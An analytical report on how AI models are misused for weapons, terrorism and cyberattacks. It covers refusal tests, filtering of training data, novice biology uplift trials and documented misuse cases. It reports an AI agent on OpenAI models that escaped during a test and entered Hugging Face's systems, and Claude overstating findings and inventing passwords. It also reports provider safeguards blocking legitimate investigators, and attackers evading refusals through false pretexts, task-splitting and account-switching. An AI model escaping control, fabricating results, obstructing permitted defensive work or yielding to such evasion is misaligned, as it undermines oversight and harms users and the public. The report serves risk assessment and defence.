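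The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they first refused or warned that the request was dangerous, then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help with a weapon or an attack beyond what an ordinary web search would provide.

Testers requested the same technical content while stating a harmful purpose, giving no purpose, or claiming to be researchers. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user said they wanted to cause harm and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and a model can't check this from one message.

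Refusals also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. Developers may have concentrated on the dangerous questions they expected people to ask.

Being open or closed did not distinguish the safer models from the rest. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and MiniMax, a Chinese open-weight model, ranked close behind. This makes sense because a developer can train an open model to refuse as carefully as a closed one, and publishing the weights doesn't change how the unaltered model responds.

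Releasing a model's weights does allow people to change its responses. Third parties had already removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models in the pilot, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Anyone could download both from well-known sites. If every model gave about the same number of responses and the overall refusal rate includes these two, the other 25 models refused about 61% of the time.

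The pilot tested four closed models, too few for a reliable comparison with 23 open ones. It also used single requests, so it left out one of the main advantages of closed models, which is that the company can notice suspicious patterns of use. The pilot is therefore good evidence that trained refusals are unreliable in both kinds of model, but not that the two kinds are equally safe to offer to the public.

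Most of what it measured was also well short of a catastrophe. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. Because this category includes ordinary explosives, the result shows that safeguards fail on dangerous subjects, but not how many models could help to kill thousands of people.

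### Filtering the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents about it from the training data. If this works, someone who modifies the model has much less dangerous knowledge to recover.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested filtering knowledge related to biological threats out of training data. Models trained on the filtered data did no better than random guessing at completing sentences about the subject, while their general knowledge was largely unaffected. The paper also compared filtering with circuit-breaking, which trains a finished model so that its processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. The two methods worked about equally well, with circuit-breaking slightly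 better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on sentence completion.

Those tests used unaltered models, and filtering has a bigger advantage once a model has been altered. Tse and colleagues cite several studies, including *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after training. They consider filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight developers.

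The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, although it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and O'Brien helped to write both papers, so this favourable account is partly a review of their own work.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two models scored about the same.

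*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* offers the hopeful reading that if less biology in training didn't make gpt-oss worse, adding more might not quickly make it better, which would limit what an attacker could gain. But the paper acknowledges that further training on biology might still have raised the model's scores. The result is at least a warning that filtering training data can leave a model with nearly as much knowledge as before.

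Casper and colleagues suggest that the success of filtering depends on its details, which developers often don't publish. Removing whole areas of science has worked better than removing narrow topics, perhaps because a model can infer a narrow topic from related material. Filtering has done little to change general tendencies, such as whether a model uses abusive language or refuses harmful requests.

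Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that a person gives it. For example, it may be able to explain a relevant scientific paper and answer questions about it. Filtering therefore most hinders people who don't know what to look for. It would hinder an expert in a state weapons programme much less, because the expert already has the documents and understands them.

Cyber abilities are harder than biological ones to remove by filtering training data, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A model trained without examples of software flaws could hardly help a company find flaws in its own products, and a model trained to write good code will learn a lot about how code fails.

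It is also unclear how well filtering works for the largest models. Casper and colleagues point out that bigger models may need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each document and may infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A developer may discover that the filtering failed only at the end of an expensive training run, and may then have to start again.

### Matching tests to attackers

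Filtering could be quite effective against a novice but nearly useless against a state laboratory, so a test result means little without a description of the attacker. Two proposals from 2026 would require developers to describe the attacker. Zhang suggests recording six attributes before testing: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure such as laboratories or servers, money, and time. Medical researchers similarly publish their plans before a trial, which makes it harder to change what the trial measures after seeing the results.

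Of the items on this checklist, OpenAI's gpt-oss study clearly specifies the attackers' technical skill and computing budget, but it gives little detail about their laboratory or how much time they would have to use it. The people who alter the model would be experts, while the definition of High is about help for novices, so a complete description would cover both groups and explain how the novices get the altered model.

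Whether a model is judged dangerous can depend on the assumed attacker. Zhang reports that in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That assessment does not cover a lone novice, who would lack the laboratory and staff to use the same help.

Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups by what they can do to a model:

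- Ordinary users don't alter the weights, but can use jailbreaks and other tools that people have published.
- Skilled developers can make some changes using one machine and publicly available tools.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the model's own developer.

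Tech Against Terrorism's pilot comes closest to testing what ordinary users could do, although it used no jailbreaks. OpenAI's study tested what something like a professional team with a large budget could do. An open release reaches all four groups at once, and the less skilled groups can download any modified versions that the more skilled ones publish.

For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a well-resourced actor could get an open model to do. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards can reduce the risk. They don't say how much lower it should be, which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

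Under their framework, a developer can publish a model without restrictions only if the risk remains acceptable for altered versions too. Otherwise it should restrict access, release the model in stages or suspend the release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar process, in which a developer widens access only as the evidence supports it. Monitored access and hosted fine-tuning are possible steps before publication. The company notes that a model it holds back may become less risky as the world changes.

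The results of even a well-designed test can go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever the training, the tools a model can use or the form of release changes significantly. But once a model's weights are published, other people make most of the changes, and they have no duty to tell anyone. Attackers can also return to an old model with methods that did not exist when its developer tested it.

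Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The uncertainty is greater for open models because no one knows how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. Thinking Machines is offering grants for research on how safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data and effort. Such research could let a developer estimate how much of these each kind of attacker would need to make a model dangerous, instead of reporting only whether one team at one company managed it.

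## Trials of whether AI helps novices do biology

A model that beats experts on written questions might still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people. They randomly assign participants to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone, give both groups the same task, and measure the difference in their results, which is called the uplift.

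Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more skilled or more determined. The internet-only group is the baseline, so these trials measure what models add to web search, not the added risk of releasing one more model.

The first trials were small and tested only written plans and answers. In 2024, RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without models. In OpenAI's trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, participants who used GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

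*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested novices in a laboratory, on the grounds that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, attempted a standard procedure with bacteria. The difference between the groups with and without AI was not statistically significant, as one would expect with only ten people.

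### The eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. Between June and August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

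All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models. They then had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the procedures and materials themselves. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial can't reproduce by itself. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also published the success rates for each task.

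| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without. That difference was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to be significant by chance.

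Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because a person who gets ahead early is counted again at each later step. It still suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even if no more of them finished.

### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

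The main result is very uncertain because it rests on only nine completions. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal. The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that models don't help.

The estimated completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

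The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming that 19% of people would finish without models and 40% with them. The trial rules out a rate as high as 40% for these novices and models, because about 31 people in the model group would have finished at that rate, far more than did. It is also strong evidence against a tenfold increase like the one in the earlier invented example, at least for these tasks.

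Doubling novices' chance of success would double the expected harm from novice attackers. An effect too small for this trial to detect could therefore still matter a great deal if success meant a pandemic.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise figure. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Most of the successes came from the easier tasks, so the estimate is a good guide to the hard tasks only if models help with both in similar ways.

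Experts had disagreed about how much novices could do by themselves, according to a METR essay by one of the trial's senior authors. More than half the internet group, who worked without models, managed to grow cells, which many people had thought would require a teacher. If other laboratory skills are as easy to learn, the baseline risk from novices is higher than those people assumed, with or without AI.

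### Trials on computer tasks

A second trial published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. (The lead author is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) It tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biological threats. The problems included multiple-choice questions about viruses and longer coding tasks, and participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest.

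The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure compares odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The share of correct answers was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models were right about three and a half times as often. That is still a large gain, but they also got more than four out of five answers wrong.

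The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, each in one randomly assigned condition. Ten people without such backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. With so few people, a handful of quick learners could noticeably change the scores.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the question sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models. They might have outscored the novices if they had been able to use them.

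Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using models scored 25%. Some novices evidently asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. A would-be attacker who learned to use the models well could get more out of them than these novices did.

UK AISI found a similar effect on written work. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI models as for people with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54%, less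 than three times as high.

Transformer also reported that UK AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. To measure uplift, we would also need to know how many would have succeeded without the model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, slightly more people finished without a model than with one.

### Why the results are compatible

The two 2026 trials measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas Hong and colleagues counted physical results that a person could only get by choosing correctly and then carrying out the work. Both trials used models from the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so newer models can't explain the difference between their results.

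The internet group in the laboratory also had more than 150 hours to find instructions and learn from mistakes. A model may save a lot of time on an exam question but help less when someone has eight weeks to search. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn a procedure better by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

One result from the computer tasks supports this explanation. Novices did about equally well on the virology design problem with and without models. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the most important scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. Models might likewise give little advantage to an attacker who already has good written sources.

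The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right materials before starting hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them finished, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

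Many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. Participants could choose their materials entirely on a computer, where models should have been most useful.

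The 29 may have been more careful than the others in general, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. Even so, the finding suggests that a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift, because developers can correct a model's mistakes within months, while practical skill improves slowly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The newer models also handled badly written questions better.

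### The argument about motivated users

Before the trial's results were published, two RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. They thought that a motivated person could develop a biological weapon with good written guidance, and that existing models could provide it.

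Judging by the laboratory trial, Brent and McKelvey were probably right that some people can learn from text, but too confident about the text that models were producing in 2025. Some novices completed difficult work without a teacher, so tacit knowledge is not an absolute barrier. But having a model didn't detectably increase the number who finished, and the transcripts show that the guidance was often wrong.

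The trial can't show whether AI helps highly motivated novices do biology. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks outside the sessions. An attacker could practise for years, ask other people for help and use every model available. But participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

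People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. They should have been if determination to use the models were enough, so this is evidence against Brent and McKelvey. The evidence is weak, though, because people may have used the models more when they were struggling.

### Trained scientists and newer models

People with some training may gain more from a model than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that trained users can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, and that experts can use models to work in neighbouring fields. But several scientists who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in April 2026 concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned, however, that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

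That warning could reconcile the two views. A novice may think a model is helping a lot while following its bad advice, whereas a trained biologist working just outside their specialty knows enough to catch many of the mistakes. If so, people with intermediate expertise would gain more in practice than complete beginners or leading specialists. No published trial has tested this in a laboratory.

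In a written test, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours of working time to produce a full protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

| Help available | People | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
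| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those from a control group of six people who had only the internet. But no one produced a complete protocol, and even the best contained two critical failures. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using the older Opus 4.5, possibly because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over four days instead of three. With groups this small, such details can matter as much as the choice of model.

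In a second test, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on an unworkable idea without pointing out that it wouldn't work. Since all ten biologists had the model, the test measured the quality of their plans but not how much the model contributed to it.

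Anthropic was more concerned about its later model, Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model did not reach its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is the company's overall assessment of its own model, not the result of a trial with such attackers.

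Evidence from ordinary science suggests that the gap between written work and laboratory work persists. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) reported on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. *TwinLab-Bench* (November 2026) tested whether models can design their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100.

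Designing a new experiment is harder than helping someone follow a known procedure, so a low score on experiment design doesn't mean that 2026 models would fail to help a novice. Only another laboratory trial could show whether they would, and none with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. The September review still relied on the trial from mid-2025. Active Site intends to repeat its study, but the first one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR. AI companies released four new leading models during that first study.

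### Applying the results to open models and states

No published trial has randomly assigned people to an open-weight or a closed model and compared what they achieved in biology. Open-weight developers have also published very little about uplift from their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covered seven developers and found a reported trial only from Anthropic. The other six included Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), all of which had published the weights of leading models.

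The closest thing to a direct comparison of open and closed models has no human participants. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight and closed models on the same tasks with specialist biology software. The models could do many of the first steps, but not reliably. The leading closed models often refused risky requests, or their filters blocked the requests. For a novice, the main difference between an open and a closed model may therefore be whether it answers risky requests.

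The human trials mostly leave out the difference in safeguards between open-weight and closed models. Hong and colleagues used closed models with the safety classifiers switched off, and Anthropic removed its model's safeguards. These conditions are closer to using an altered open-weight model than a company's normal product. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, about 90% of participants who had models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, but the trial took place in 2025, and some closed models have since become stricter.

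Applying the laboratory result to an open-weight model assumes that the model is about as good at biology as the closed models of mid-2025, that novices can get it running, and that they would use it as well as the trial's participants used the closed models. Open models lag closed ones by several months to a year, so the first assumption was probably true of the best open models by mid-2026. The strongest open models at the end of 2026 are likely to be better than the models in the trial, so the result may understate how much they help.

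A trial that measured marginal risk directly would give one group the new open model and the other group the best model that attackers could already use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted a similar design, but the task was to speed up a program and both models were closed. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Replacing one of these models with an open-weight model would show how much the lag between open and closed models matters to users.

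No published trial has included a state-level team. Hong and colleagues studied people working alone, and the biologists Anthropic studied had no experience with weapons. A state programme's trained staff can already do the tasks that most of the novices failed. A model might help them more with designing something new, which these trials didn't test in the laboratory. Applying the novice results to states requires assuming that uplift is similar for people with very different skills and goals, and there is no good reason to think so.

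METR considers trials with expert teams feasible but much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, it is unclear how to score research that nobody has done before, and dangerous subjects need closer supervision. UK AISI has also commissioned a trial on cyberattacks, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which studied hackers below expert level.

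METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the model's safeguards. As METR acknowledges, this works only for releases that can be reversed. With an open-weight model, the trial would have to finish before the developer published the weights. Moonshot AI planned to leave 11 days between releasing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, but the laboratory trial took eight weeks, not counting preparation. An open-weight developer could instead rely on a trial of a closed model with similar abilities, but only if somebody had run one in time.

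## Recorded misuse of open and closed models

Unlike supervised trials with volunteers, records of real plots and attacks show what people have already done with AI. The best-documented cases involve closed models, partly because the companies that run those models can see how people use them.

Tech Against Terrorism, whose benchmark tested how often models refuse terrorist requests, also tracks incidents. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, the tracker lists over 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, violent extremists or perpetrators of mass violence used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

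That is two or three deaths per case on average, far short of catastrophic misuse. A link to a death also doesn't mean that AI caused it, since the attacker might have managed with a search engine. In May 2026, Indian investigators filed charges over a bombing in Delhi the previous November. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that investigators reportedly said the main suspect had used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. ChatGPT is a closed product, but this case became public through a criminal investigation, and it is hard to tell how much the chatbot added to the videos.

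### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among their tools, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Former members said both main factions had set up special units to query the models and pass the answers to commanders.

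Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, bringing laptops, setting up accounts and teaching people how to jailbreak the models. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The models sometimes refused requests about weapons and attacks, but the units considered these refusals manageable and responded by rephrasing the request, asking their trainers for help or switching accounts.

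Most of these tools are closed. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the units managed accounts and paid subscriptions, so they probably used hosted services rather than private copies.

Former members said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives and attack with smaller, better-coordinated units. Juelich didn't measure how much it helped, and she doesn't claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some of the people she interviewed were open to using mass-casualty weapons, though the factions had used AI only for conventional weapons.

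In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), from MCAC, a security centre in Maryland, Juelich explained that she needed a lot of time to win people's trust, even after working on Boko Haram for almost a decade. Her interviews are unusually valuable because they don't depend on AI companies noticing misuse, but they rely on the memory and honesty of former fighters, who may have exaggerated what AI did for them. Even so, the reports of switching accounts are a reason to doubt that bans alone can stop an organised group.

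### Cyberattacks that AI companies detected

Companies have published much more about cyberattacks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its closed programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

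According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security companies and to be running defensive tests, and by dividing each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then searched for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in mainly to choose targets and approve important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

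The model also slowed the group down because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the activity, banning accounts and warning victims. Its monitoring limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

A similar group might no longer need a closed model. In the British tests of July 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far through a simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after finding this campaign. A state-sponsored group could afford to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no AI company could see the pattern of requests or ban anyone.

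Later cases suggest that this way of working has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

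Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. A third group, in China, which included two undergraduates, used Claude around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products. One automated search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

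Anthropic concluded from such cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It described the cases as the most notable it had found, not as typical misuse. The American radio station WDBO reported that the company had also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, but such research is a long way from a working weapon.

Nearly all the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case, of distillation, that used its more capable Fable or Mythos models. This could be because the stronger safeguards on those models worked or because their misusers were better at hiding.

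A study that didn't rely on company records had less alarming findings. Researchers from three British universities analysed more than 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and found that criminals were still struggling to benefit much from AI. According to Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026), coding assistants were most useful to people who were already skilled, and the safeguards in major chatbots limited some harmful uses.

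Both accounts could be accurate, because forum posts describe ordinary criminals' experience, while Anthropic selected its most striking cases. State-sponsored hackers are also unlikely to discuss their work on a criminal forum. The study is good evidence that access to AI hadn't turned most would-be criminals into capable hackers, but weak evidence about the few who could do the most damage.

Many of the cases companies publish are also minor compared with a catastrophe. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for instance, describes accounts that used ChatGPT to run fake personas and encourage an influencer to criticise the United States.

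### Traces of open-weight misuse

Far fewer public cases involve open weights, and the clearest ones came to light because the same people also used a closed model. In 2025, OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT to research and refine automated phishing. The users wanted to run the finished system on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI could see the preparation on ChatGPT but not what happened afterwards. The users may have run the system on a private copy of DeepSeek, used the company's hosted service or given up.

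Anthropic found a more advanced project in Mali, where someone who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can identify people by their voices and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The builder removed the check for a court order from the dossier feature.

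The finished platform runs entirely on local machines with local models. Anthropic didn't name those models, but they are probably open-weight, since closed developers rarely share their weights. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work done with Claude but did not affect the platform. This case involves state mass surveillance rather than a lethal attack, but a ban would have the same limited effect on a criminal group that designed a tool with a closed model and ran it with an open one.

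GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that criminals can also buy "dark" models that come without safeguards or with illegal uses built in. These products could be altered open-weight models, or they could secretly pass requests to a jailbroken closed model. This market therefore shows that criminals want models without safeguards, but not how many criminals use open-weight ones.

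There appears to be no public record of a deadly attack planned with a privately run open-weight model. If one had happened, the public might well not know which model the attacker used.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, found an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the agent was running on OpenAI's own models, which had escaped during a test. If the attacker had been a person with a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider could have identified the model.

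The incident is better known for what happened during the investigation. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company.

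OpenAI confirmed part of this account, writing that Hugging Face had already begun its investigation with "their own open-source models" when the two companies made contact. OpenAI did not mention the blocked requests, so the evidence for those comes from Hugging Face, which did not name the providers.

Hugging Face benefits when people choose open models, and The Next Web describes the company's chief executive as an interested party who had also sought $100 million of computing power from OpenAI. But the company wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards, and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

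OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. A small company that has never thought about AI-assisted attacks probably won't have joined such a programme before an attack, and it may not have the hardware to run GLM-5.2 either.

### Why the counts are not comparable

The way these cases came to light strongly affects which models appear in them.

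| Case | Model | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi bombing | ChatGPT (closed) | Criminal investigation |
| Boko Haram | Mostly closed models, through accounts | Interviews with former members |
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Russian espionage, ShinyHunters affiliates and Chinese exploit research | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's monitoring |
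| Phishing automation | ChatGPT to develop it, DeepSeek intended to run it | OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT |
| Malian surveillance platform | Claude to build it, local models to run it | Anthropic's monitoring of Claude |

The developer of a closed model can search its own records for misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The developer of an open-weight model can't produce a similar figure for downloaded copies.

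Suppose that 1,000 people misuse closed models and another 1,000 misuse open ones on private machines. If companies detect 30% of the first group, and police and researchers discover 2% of the second, the public record will contain 300 cases involving closed models and 20 involving open ones. Misuse of closed models will look 15 times as common, though the true numbers are equal. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

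The bias doesn't prove that many open-weight cases are hidden. Police can find a model on a seized computer, and a company that hosts an open-weight model may notice suspicious requests. But the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that open weights are safer. The hundreds of banned Claude accounts aren't evidence that closed models are more dangerous either, since each ban also shows the developer cutting off a user's access, which it could not do with a downloaded copy.

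Developers of closed models also miss some misuse. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. The cases companies publish exclude any misuse they didn't detect or chose not to disclose.

Adding up the companies' reports would not solve the problem. Attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains, so each company may see only part of it. The total could also count the same attacker twice. In October 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it had previously disrupted an actor that Anthropic had just reported.

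Terrorist misuse is especially easy to overlook because nobody is responsible for collecting all the evidence. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ban terrorist use but do not treat terrorism as a separate risk in their main safety frameworks. He proposes that companies and governments share a system for collecting and checking reports of terrorist misuse. Heath runs an AI safety company and consults for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he might benefit from more work of this kind.

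Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, suggests a centre where officials with security clearance and company representatives could combine their information. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), she says that companies may see suspicious users, intelligence agencies may have classified reports, and researchers may learn things from interviews. Her proposal is more likely to uncover private use of open weights than relying on AI companies alone, because intelligence agencies and researchers don't need a provider's records.

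### How terrorists choose technology

Many terrorism researchers expect AI to change terrorism only gradually. CSIS's brief argues that most terrorist groups are conservative about technology because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole network. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. Groups usually adopt tools that are already widespread, as the Islamic State did with social media.

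The Council of Europe also finds that many attacks in Europe use simple methods, although technology plays a key role in preparing and publicising them. Broekaret and Clarke point out that innovation does not necessarily make a group's violence more effective, because the group may only be changing how it raises money or makes propaganda.

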